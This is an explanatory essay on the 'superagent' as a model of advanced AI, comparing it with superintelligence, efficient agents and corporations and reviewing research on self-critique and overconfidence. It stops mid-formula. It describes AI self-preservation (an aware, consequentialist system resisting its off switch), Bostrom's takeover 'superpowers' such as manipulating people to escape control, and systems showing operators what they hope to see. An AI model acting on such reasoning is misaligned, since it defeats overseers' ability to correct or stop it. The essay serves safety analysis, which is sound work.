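# The superagent as a model of advanced AI and the superhuman capabilities that matter for safety

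## What a superagent is

A superagent is an actor that sets and achieves goals much more efficiently and reliably than any single human. It need not be more intelligent than a human. Most of its advantage comes from consistently doing what capable people do only occasionally, such as thinking a few steps ahead, starting early, or abandoning an approach that isn't working. The idea comes from discussions of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of the scenarios that worry people in that field depend on how well a system can act in the world, which is different from how much it knows.

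Suppose a university researcher who is good at her job has to organize a two-day workshop in six months. In the first week she books a room and lists speakers, then turns to more urgent work because six months feels like plenty of time. In the fifth month she sends the invitations one by one, rewriting each twice, and leaves out the best-known speaker because asking seems presumptuous. Two of the speakers who accept need visas, which take ten weeks. She spends the last two weeks fixing problems that half an hour of thought in the first week would have prevented.

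A superagent with the same task would work backwards from the date, and it would need no insight that the researcher lacks. On the first day it would look for the steps with long waiting times, see that visas are among them, and send the invitations that afternoon, including one to the famous speaker, since a refusal would do almost no harm. It would give the replies to one helper, the travel to another and the budget to a third, compare their progress with the plan every day, and line up reserve speakers before anybody cancelled. If the researcher's real aim was to find partners for a grant, and ten phone calls would do that better, it would recommend the phone calls.

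Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and a goal is an outcome that guides the choice. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the writing on this subject, has an index page called *Agency*. Its introduction, last edited by Roman Leventov in 2022, treats agency as a matter of degree: the more agentic a being is, the better an observer can predict its actions from its goals. The introduction also distinguishes two ways of lacking agency. A rock has no goals and cannot act, while a child whom adults allow no freedom has goals but cannot act on them.

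A language model on its own is a little like the child. It can write a plan for the workshop, but it can't send an invitation unless someone connects it to an email account. A scaffold is the software that makes such connections and gives a model tools, memory and instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which can make a system better at mathematics. The helpers in the workshop story are subagents, which are agents (often copies of the same model) to which another agent gives part of a task.

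An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. An agent organising a workshop could be very efficient and still be misaligned, for example if it falsely told each speaker that all the others had already accepted.

### The definition and the ten properties

This sense of the term comes from "Possible Principles of Superagency", which a writer using the name Mariven posted on LessWrong on 10 January 2026, according to the listing in *Agency*. The word had appeared on the forum by September 2025, when a member called jchan asked how the current way of building AI could give rise to "superagency".

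Mariven defines superagentic actors as those that set and achieve goals that serve some end, and do so with "significantly greater efficiency and reliability" than one person working alone could. The definition takes the end as given, though it might come from a person or a training process. The superagent sets the intermediate goals. In the workshop case, the end is a successful event, and the superagent adopts the goal "all visas approved by the fourth month" because it serves that end.

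Efficiency and reliability are separate requirements. An actor that works ten times as fast as a human but ruins every third project is efficient but unreliable. Reliability also matters more as projects grow longer. If a project has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed, and nobody can repair a failure, an actor that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the project with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 95%. The odds are better in real projects because people and AI systems can notice errors and go back. Still, a small difference in reliability at each step could determine whether an actor completes most large projects or fails at most of them.

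Mariven lists ten properties that could make an actor a superagent:

1. Directedness: it monitors its own work, notices when a line of effort is unproductive, and changes course without regret.
2. Alignment: it keeps checking that what it is doing serves its end, and that nothing else would serve the end better.
3. Uninhibitedness: feelings of courtesy, fairness, guilt or honour do not hold it back.
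4. Foresight: it does not make mistakes that it could have predicted from what it already knew.
5. Parallelization: it pursues many lines of thought or action at the same time and coordinates them.
6. Planning: it treats a date years away as concretely as today, and acts now for the sake of options it will want then.
7. Flow: starting, continuing and switching tasks cost it very little, so it has no willpower to ration.
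8. Deduction: it infers hidden facts from large amounts of scattered and seemingly unrelated data.
9. Experimentation: it chooses actions that influence people and systems and also draw information out of them.
10. Meta-agency: it regards itself as a system that it can improve, and it works on the improvement.

These ten properties are routes to superagency. Mariven does not require an actor to have all of them, or draw a line at which an ordinary agent becomes a superagent. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a system qualifies without either being wrong about the facts. Asking which of the properties a system has, and how strongly, is usually more informative than asking whether it is a superagent.

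The third item, uninhibitedness, is the absence of a restraint, whereas the other nine are abilities. Mariven accepts that uninhibitedness entails psychopathy, but adds that a superagent's goals could still include respect for other people, which it would then pursue more effectively than most of us do.

In the second item, Mariven uses "alignment" to mean only that an agent's actions fit the agent's own end, whatever that end is. The word has another meaning in AI safety, where Bengio and colleagues define it as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. To check for alignment in Mariven's sense, the agent asks what it is doing this for, whether the work helps, and whether it could do anything better. It then asks the same questions about any further end that this one serves. Mariven gives the example of political protest, arguing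 that people join out of cultural habit and that it is almost never the best use of a supporter's time. The post offers no evidence for this, and a social scientist might well dispute it, but the check doesn't depend on the example.

An agent can be fully aligned in one sense and misaligned in the other. A swindler who spends time only on what brings in money is aligned in Mariven's sense, but an AI system with the same aim and discipline would be badly misaligned in the ordinary sense, and its discipline would make it more harmful.

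Two other uses of the vocabulary are easy to confuse with Mariven's. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato (2025), in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to their book *Superagency*, apply it to people who gain more control over their own lives because AI amplifies what they can do. Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, uses "superagent" for any whole made up of subagents, such as a corporation made up of departments or a state made up of citizens, whether or not the whole is especially effective.

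### Which superagents might come first

Mariven makes three claims about how superagents will arrive. One is that a brief era of superagents will likely come before the first superintelligences, systems that outperform the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. Mariven reasons that most human failures on the list are failures of consistency. People know they should back up their files and prepare their slides early, and they could do both. An AI system of roughly human intelligence that always did such things might therefore overtake humans as an agent well before it overtook them as a thinker. Mariven doesn't estimate how long the era would last or propose a way to measure when it begins.

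Mariven claims that the first superagents will probably be one or more humans working with well-scaffolded AI systems. A cluster of AI systems could in principle be a superagent without humans, but Mariven thinks humans still have some properties vital to agency that AI has not fully acquired. Mariven doesn't specify these properties.

A project from September 2026 bears on both claims. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995. Checking the proof by computer required rewriting it in a programming language called Lean, along with much of the published mathematics Wiles relied on, and spelling out every step that a human reader would fill in. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on this since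 2024, and people expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

Only one person directed the agents. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic with a group at Columbia University, occasionally gave them high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents did the rest of the mathematical work, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument that human mathematicians had already written. The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

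The effort succeeded after Anthropic's researchers moved it to a different scaffold. They combined software for running many agents with a platform called Prove2Me. Peng and Shuze Chen built Prove2Me with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory. The platform keeps a map of all the theorem statements and the dependencies between them. An agent that has forgotten what the team was doing can consult the map to see what to prove next. The platform also stores a description of each statement in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse each other's results.

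This fits Mariven's claim about mixed teams fairly well, though the humans' part was already small. Peng chose the goal, and humans decided to change the scaffold when the first approach was failing. In Mariven's terms, that decision is an act of directedness, and the agents had not made it themselves. The case may not generalise far. Much of the team's reliability came from Lean, which rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the organiser of a workshop has no comparable checker.

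The case fits the claim about timing less well. Anthropic attributes the failure of the early attempts to problems with memory and cooperation, and does not cite the difficulty of the mathematics. The company also contrasts the project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. In this field, then, intellectual ability seems to have advanced faster than agency, the reverse of the order Mariven expects. This suggests that the order may differ between fields, but it does not refute Mariven, because a superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything, not just mathematics.

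The agents' achievement was mostly one of execution. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks the result shows what formalisation can now do but tells us nothing about mathematics. We would judge the achievements of a superagent that was no cleverer than its human rivals in much the same way.

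Mariven also claims that the ten properties will probably go together in very capable actors, but that in the transitional period a system might have some and lack others. The Fermat agents, for example, could work in parallel for days before they could keep track of what they were jointly doing. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". In February 2026 they reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Any such list goes out of date quickly, but the unevenness has lasted longer. It means that evidence of one property in a system is weak evidence of the others.

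### An idealised model

No existing system has all ten properties in full, and perhaps none ever will. The superagent is an idealisation, like the frictionless surface in physics or the perfectly informed buyer in economics. It lets people remove one limitation at a time and work out what would follow. For example, they can ask which human safeguards that rely on fatigue would stop working if an agent never tired, or whether an agent that could run a thousand conversations at once would still need accomplices. Because such a system might be dangerous, it is useful to be able to reason about these questions before anyone builds it.

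The model doesn't account for the resources an agent uses. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), and an agent with a limited budget has to decide how much checking to do. The properties are also less independent than the list suggests. An agent that keeps searching for possible errors, as foresight requires, gives up some of the uninterrupted progress that Mariven calls flow. The post mostly treats other people and institutions as systems to predict and influence, although in practice they would notice a very effective actor and respond to it. Mariven does acknowledge that a superagent can still make mistakes when the world contains structure it didn't know about, or when a large system is too complex to predict.

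The superagent model also assumes that the agent has stable goals. According to the definition in *Agency*, an observer can predict a strongly agentic being's actions from its goals, but this works only if the being has goals that stay reasonably fixed from one situation to the next. A language model that organises a workshop scrupulously under one set of instructions, and lies to the speakers under a slightly different set, may have no single goal from which an observer could predict both behaviours.

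## How superagents differ from superintelligences, efficient agents and companies

Writers on AI safety had several idealised agents before Mariven described the superagent, and people often use the wrong one. A superagent only has to be better than a single human at getting things done. Most of the older ideals demand more, usually more intelligence, though some involve no action at all.

### Three superintelligences and six superpowers

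*How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition doesn't require the intellect to want anything, so a system could qualify by answering other people's questions brilliantly, without ever starting a project of its own. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the term "advanced nonagent" for a powerful program that doesn't observe, plan and act as agents do. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of Arbital's entries on alignment.) A superagent is roughly the opposite, since it has to act but may be no smarter than we are.

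Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a reference page by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the simplest as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, a page there by Pablo and Leo, describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for an online reading group on the book. The notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster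 than one.

A superagent doesn't have to be any of these. It gains time mostly by not wasting it. Mariven thinks that people manage only a few hours of peak intellectual work a day. If that means three hours, an actor that thought no faster than a human but worked at its peak around the clock would do eight times as much. Hardware allows much larger gains in principle. Bostrom estimates that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons, although that doesn't mean a computer would think ten million times faster.

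Superagents overlap most with collective superintelligence, because a superagent that hands work to subagents is a collective. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group of humans. He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three could eventually do the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly. A superagent might eventually build superintelligence too, since humans of ordinary intelligence are already trying to.

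Some skills would matter more than others to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. Bostrom picks out six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control.
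- Hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure.
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for a takeover.

An AI might start with only one or two of these and use them to acquire the rest. A system that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. But Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could break into computers better than any living hacker would not have a hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, working together, could still keep it out.

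This is a much higher standard than Mariven's comparison with one person. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines strategically superhuman agents as better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, which puts them somewhere in between. A well-organized group of people could therefore still outperform a superagent.

Bostrom has another idea that is closer to Mariven's. He imagines a "wise singleton", an actor that is patient, understands the risks to its existence, coordinates perfectly with itself and has no opponents. He concludes that it would need surprisingly few other capabilities to take over much of the accessible universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. This supports Mariven's view that a great deal of power comes from steadiness rather than cleverness. But most actors have opponents, and an actor without any has already got past the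 hardest part of taking over.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their great power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with more intelligence but not vastly more power. One member of the reading group suggested that humans owe their position more to better ways of storing and passing on information than to general intelligence. If either is right, measures of intelligence are a poor guide to danger, and it makes more sense to ask directly how well a system gets results.

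### Properties that create particular safety problems

In *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky lists properties that could each make some safety problem real, rather than describing one ideal agent. He deliberately leaves the word "advanced" informal. He doesn't care whether a philosopher would call a program intelligent if it is building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy).

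Some of the properties have absolute thresholds, which don't depend on how good humans are. These include consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their expected consequences, and "big-picture strategic awareness", which means knowing important general facts about the world, such as that one runs on a computer and that the computer has an off switch. Arbital uses the off switch to show how two such properties combine. If a system knows that being switched off would make it less likely to achieve its goals, and it can work backwards from its goals to actions across different subjects, then it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

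The ability to connect different subjects matters here. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can learn from the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky thought the machine learning systems of his time were like the bee and the beaver, and nowhere near resisting shutdown. Current language models can explain that they run on hardware that people can switch off, so one of the two conditions is no longer very reassuring.

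Other properties have relative thresholds, which depend on human abilities. A system might model human psychology well enough to guess what its operators hope to see, and then show it to them. It might gain capabilities faster than people can respond. Arbital also puts efficiency and cognitive uncontainability in this group.

Superagency is a relative threshold too, but several of Mariven's ten properties depend on absolute thresholds. An agent can't plan without some form of consequentialism, or work on improving itself without knowing something about itself. None of the ten requires an agent to know that it has an off switch, so an AI system might organise workshops superbly without knowing this, in which case the off-switch problem wouldn't arise. Relying on this is not very safe, because an agent with good foresight looks for anything that might interrupt its work, and the switch is an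 obvious candidate.

### Agents whose mistakes nobody can predict

An efficient agent is one whose errors you can't predict and whose strategies you can't improve on. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats these as separate conditions, each relative to a particular observer and within a particular domain.

The condition on errors is epistemic efficiency. It holds if you can't tell in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. Let X be the true value of some quantity, A the agent's estimate of it, and I everything you know, including A. Then the error you expect is zero:

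E[A − X | I] = 0

It follows that your own best estimate of X is A, so you may as well copy the agent. The agent can still be wrong. Even a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, and its estimate could be 10% too high. But you couldn't know this beforehand, because any reasoning you used to find the error would also be available to the superintelligence, which would make the correction itself.

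The condition on strategies is instrumental efficiency. It holds if the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one you can think of. If s* is the agent's strategy, S is the set of strategies that you can think of and that are open to the agent, and EU is expected utility according to the agent's preferences, then:

EU(s*) ≥ EU(s) for every s in S

This allows people to draw some conclusions about an agent much cleverer than themselves. Consider a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that it would trade peacefully with humans because trade would bring it a million paperclips, and you think of a plan that would bring it two million. You can conclude that the AI won't choose trade, unless your plan has a hidden flaw or trade would bring more paperclips than anyone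 expected. It won't necessarily follow your plan, since it may have a better one.

Efficiency resembles Mariven's foresight, but an agent with foresight avoids mistakes it could have predicted from what it knew, while an efficient agent avoids mistakes you could have predicted from what you know. An efficient agent therefore has to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as yours. If a superagent books a hotel that every local resident knows will be closed for repairs, and it had no way of finding this out, its foresight has not failed, but it is inefficient relative to the residents.

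Yudkowsky thinks an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent. A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that the converse also holds, because a superintelligence would make no errors that humans could predict. Predicting one's own errors is a cognitive task, and a superintelligence is better than humans at cognitive tasks, so it could predict any such error too and correct it.

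The proof works only if a superintelligence is better than humans at every task. The usual definition requires only "virtually every" task, so humans could still be better at a few. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, which sets out a scale of ability relative to humans, allows for an AI that plays a game well enough to shock the masters but occasionally makes a move they can see is wrong.

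### Options that humans would not think of

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say with confidence what it can and can't do. A novice playing a strong chess program can't list the attacks it might find, so the program is uncontainable within the game. But the novice knows it won't knock over the board, and it is easy to contain in the wider world.

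A system's ability to surprise us usually comes from superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yudkowsky notes that a less capable system might also surprise us if it searched among options that humans find hard to consider. But a very clever system sometimes has no way to surprise us. It couldn't beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, for example, because humans can already play perfectly.

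In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its solution even if they saw it. For example, someone in the 11th century would have understood how to cool a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them.

It is hard to say where we should expect the strong form, and *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated, and the methods people have discovered for exploiting it were often surprising, so a smarter agent would probably discover more. People in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated the 20th, even though human brains were much the same in both. But we know the rules of some domains precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. If this is right, we can trust limits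 on what an AI can do in a chemical reaction more than limits on what it can do in a conversation.

A superagent may be entirely containable. The workshop organiser did nothing that the researcher couldn't have thought of, and its advantage was doing it all on time. A list of forbidden actions would work better against such an agent than against a superintelligence, although somebody would still have to check thousands of actions against it. Mariven allows that superagents might act superintelligently when they infer hidden facts or draw information out of people, and the list would have gaps in those areas.

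### A chess engine and a stock market

Few systems are as clearly superhuman as a chess engine. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives ratings of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. Under the standard rating formula, the 863-point gap gives the best human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(863/400)), or about 0.7%, against the best programs. That is less than one point in a hundred games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

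Whether a chess engine is efficient depends on whose judgment it is compared with. It is certainly efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should conclude that a foolish-looking move by the engine is better than it looks. Yudkowsky's entries differ on whether it is efficient relative to grandmasters with hours to think. The entry on efficiency leaves open the possibility that a human has found a better move, but the scale of abilities puts computer chess at about the efficient level by 2016, when teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers alone. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, has since described engines as better than the best humans using the best tools, so the second view seems to have prevailed.

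A chess engine chooses moves in order to win, and does so more reliably than any person, so within chess it meets Mariven's definition of a superagent. But it can do nothing outside chess, so calling it "a superagent" is misleading unless one adds "at chess". Mariven's definition should mention domains, which it currently doesn't.

A liquid stock market is almost the reverse, and Arbital offers it as the best existing example of epistemic efficiency. Nobody can reliably use public information to predict when the price of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, will move by 10% in a month, although such moves do happen and people say afterwards that the old price was wrong. If a trader seems to have found an easy way to predict them, the method probably carries a hidden risk that will one day wipe out the gains.

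However, the market doesn't act on this knowledge. It sets prices and has no strategies to choose between. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear reactor at least as good as any human could propose. The market also has no goals, so it isn't an agent, let alone a superagent, even though no human can improve on its knowledge.

### Large companies

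People sometimes say that companies are already superintelligences that pursue profit at the expense of human welfare, and that they are the real danger. Robert Miles examines this claim in a video, *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human's range of abilities). He agrees that companies are more or less agents, because they make decisions and act to achieve goals, but whether they are superintelligent is more doubtful.

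Companies are certainly superhuman at work that many people can share. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that Boeing could design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But some tasks can't be divided up like this. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have chosen its strongest player, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that person. Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a huge number of people who chose their moves together.

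*Are corporations superintelligent*, from AISafety.info, argues that companies come closest to the collective form of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. They lack speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity, although Einstein did. *Superintelligence 5* adds that companies are often slower than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but any thinking the organisation did about theft happened months or years earlier.

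Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that companies aren't superintelligences, mainly because outsiders can see their mistakes. A superintelligence wouldn't make errors that outsiders could reliably identify. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, sometimes after many investors have known for years that the executive was a bad choice. Investors who know that a *price* is wrong can profit by trading, which corrects the price. They have no comparable way to profit from correcting the company, so the error persists.

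A commenter on the entry accepts that this may be true by definition but thinks it has little to do with safety. Hardly any argument about the dangers of AI requires a system to be smarter than humans in *every* way, and reaching that point doesn't change the kind of problem the system poses or the kind of economic value it has. Efficiency is sufficient for many of the things people worry about but necessary for almost none of them. The commenter even thinks that complete superiority would make the safety problem easier, presumably because such a system wouldn't misunderstand what people wanted. An idealised company may be a better model of advanced AI than an idealised human, though neither is very good.

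A reply below the comment defends the concept on more limited grounds. It argues that enough cognitive power should lead to efficiency, and that the concept is a short answer to anyone who claims a very capable AI would overlook an obvious strategy. The reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusions need much less. It also asserts that an AI that wasn't efficient at chess couldn't play superhuman chess. This conflicts with Arbital's scale, which has computers reaching superhuman chess by 2006 and efficiency only around 2016. On that account, computers could beat every human player for about ten years while still benefiting from human advice.

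The commenter has the stronger argument about danger. A system needs awareness and consequentialism to have a reason to protect its off switch, and companies have both because they employ people who do. But Arbital gives other reasons to think companies are less dangerous than a hostile superintelligence, and these don't depend on efficiency. Companies work at human speed and face rivals, governments and trading partners of similar ability. Executives may refuse to do what is best for the company because they could go to prison for it, and even a tobacco company's employees would probably refuse to carry out a plan to kill everyone, including themselves.

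Mariven claims that large groups of coordinated people often act superagentically, and that no one person could match the agentic capacity of Google or the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A group can outperform any one person without being efficient, which is much harder. The argument about visible mistakes still counts somewhat against Google, because Mariven's definition requires reliability, and the first property on the list is the ability to notice an unproductive course and abandon it. A company that keeps a bad chief executive for years fails at this. Google can do things that no individual could, but it is much less obvious that it wastes a smaller share of its effort than a well-organised individual does. Mariven grants that coordination between humans takes a lot of time and resources, and claims only that such groups are superagentic in many of the ten ways.

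### One person directing a dozen AI agents

Mariven expects the first superagents to be teams of this kind. The Fermat project, in which one Anthropic researcher directed dozens of Claude agents, used a larger team of the same kind, and it is fair to call that team a superagent for its task. It wasn't a collective superintelligence, because its success was in one narrow field. It also wasn't instrumentally efficient, because humans watching the early attempts could see that they were going wrong and found a better way to organise the work.

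The project also gives a reason to doubt that copies of an AI would coordinate well just because they share a goal. The Claude agents were trying to prove the same theorem, but they failed to work together until they had a shared map of what remained to be proved. Arbital lists perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies among the advantages that a paperclip maximiser could have over a company, and Bostrom expects duplicates of a digital mind to have well-aligned goals. Having the same goal may prevent office politics, but each agent still needs to know what the others have finished.

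A team of people and AI agents has properties that the agents might lack. Companies have strategic awareness and a realistic understanding of human psychology because they consist of people, and a single person can bring both to a team. Somebody who tested only the agents could therefore underestimate the team.

The team may also lack some of a company's restraints. A company planning something monstrous would need many employees to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. In a team of one person and a dozen agents, only one human could refuse. The agents might also refuse, if their developers had successfully trained them to. Courts and competitors could still restrain the team, but they act at human speed and would first have to notice the plan.

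### What each ideal implies for safety

A safety argument usually needs only one of these ideals. Assuming a stronger one than it needs makes the argument easier to dismiss, because a critic can reject the assumption and ignore the rest.

| If a system is... | it is reasonable to infer that... | but it doesn't follow that... |
|---|---|---|
| a superagent | it will achieve more than a person of similar intelligence | it can defeat a well-organised group |
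| a speed superintelligence | it can act before people have time to react | people could not understand its plans |
| the holder of a cognitive superpower | everyone else combined could not match it in that skill | it has the other five |
| strategically aware and consequentialist | it may have a reason to resist shutdown | it would succeed |
| epistemically efficient | people can't improve on its estimates | its estimates are correct, or it has any goals |
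| instrumentally efficient | it will see any opportunity that a human can see | its goals are harmful |
| cognitively uncontainable | a list of forbidden actions will have gaps | it is more capable than humans overall |

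## Foresight, or avoiding predictable mistakes

A mistake is foreseeable if the agent could have avoided it using what it already knew, by thinking a few steps ahead or running a quick check. The researcher who organised the workshop knew that some of her speakers lived abroad and that foreign visitors often need visas, but she didn't connect these facts until the fifth month. Another of Mariven's examples is failing to notice that part of a project is off course while there is still time to step in.

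A superagent would still make other mistakes. Some come from facts it had no way of knowing. If a pipe under the lecture hall is about to burst and nobody has noticed, thinking harder in the first week won't help. Others come from systems too complex for anyone to predict, such as the weather six months from now. Foresight still has some use here. The organiser can ask the speakers to arrive the evening before in case a flight might be late, even though it can't know which flight a storm will delay.

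Whether a mistake was foreseeable depends on how much checking we can reasonably expect. A survey of the building would have revealed the pipe, but hardly anybody surveys the plumbing before booking a room. It makes sense to call a mistake foreseeable only if the check that would have caught it was worth doing at the time. This is hard to judge afterwards, because the mistake then looks more obvious than it was.

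Mariven suggests several ways to give an agent foresight. It could constantly search for errors in the background. Before carrying out a plan, it could test the plan against simulated critics, clever opponents and bad luck. It could also use checklists and other infrastructure that make some errors impossible. For example, if booking software can't confirm a foreign speaker without a visa date, the organiser doesn't have to remember visas. Checklists take little effort, but they only cover errors that their writers thought of. Background searches and critics have to find new errors, so they depend much more on how capable the model is.

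### How much checking helps

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the plan. The plan succeeds with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the agent checks every step and repairs 90% of the errors, the chance of a fatal error falls to 0.2% per step, and the plan succeeds 82% of the time.

This assumes that the checks could in principle catch any error. Suppose instead that 30% of errors are invisible to every check the agent has. Even if it catches all the others, a 0.6% chance of a fatal error remains at each step, and 0.994^100 is about 55%. More generally, let n be the number of steps, p the chance of an error at each one, u the share of errors that no check can detect, c the share of the detectable errors that a single check catches, and k the number of checks. Then:

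P(success) = (1 − p[u + (1 − u)(1 − c)^k])^n

With p = 2%, c = 90% and n = 100, this gives:

| Checks at each step | Success if every error is detectable | Success if 30% of errors are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 82% | 48% |
| 2 | 98% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 55% |

In the right-hand column, the third check adds almost nothing. Halving the undetectable share to 15% would raise the ceiling to 74%, and so would halving the agent's error rate before checking. The formula leaves out later recovery from errors, which would raise these figures, and the time agents lose to false alarms.

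### Critics built from the same model

An AI agent's most readily available critic is another copy of the same model. Both learned from the same data, so if the agent wrongly states that Brazilian speakers don't need a visa, the critic will probably make the same error. Different instructions can get the critic to consider visas, but they can't supply the missing fact.

Models can also overlook errors that they know how to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took wrong answers and placed each one either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, keeping everything else the same. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as:

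1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Tsui found that language models are worse at correcting their own errors than the same errors made by a user. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, which means that a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time after its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contains few examples of people correcting themselves. Models that reason at length before answering learn from examples full of corrections, so 64.5% is probably too high for most current systems.

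As one remedy, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing the work in a fresh session, where it looks like somebody else's. I expect this to help less than the 64.5% suggests.

When Tsui presented real model errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may be errors that the models can't recognise in any setting, like the undetectable 30% in the table.

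Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested critics on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. After an agent finished a task, a critic built on the same model estimated the chance that the work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the work was correct. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

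The critics did better when told to find bugs. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the fix did fail. The share of failed tasks that reviewers confidently passed fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on good work as on bad, so it became more pessimistic without getting any better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to improve at this, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

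Kaddour and colleagues also tried something close to Mariven's background search, asking Claude to estimate its chance of success while it was still working. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed than on tasks that failed. An alarm triggered by a falling estimate would therefore go off on nearly every project.

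Overconfidence is fairly easy to fix. A standard statistical correction, based on the model's record, removed almost all of the gap between GPT's stated confidence and its results. But the correction can't show which pieces of work are bad. Given one success and one failure, GPT's standard reviewer rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The problem persists in the newer models that have replaced all three of these. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight models as agents that had to carry out tasks in an environment and report their own progress. All eight judged the outcome more accurately after a task than before it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

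### Critics built from different models

A critic from another company makes somewhat different mistakes because it was trained differently, but the overlap is large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So progress in AI lowers p but may raise u.

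Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept:

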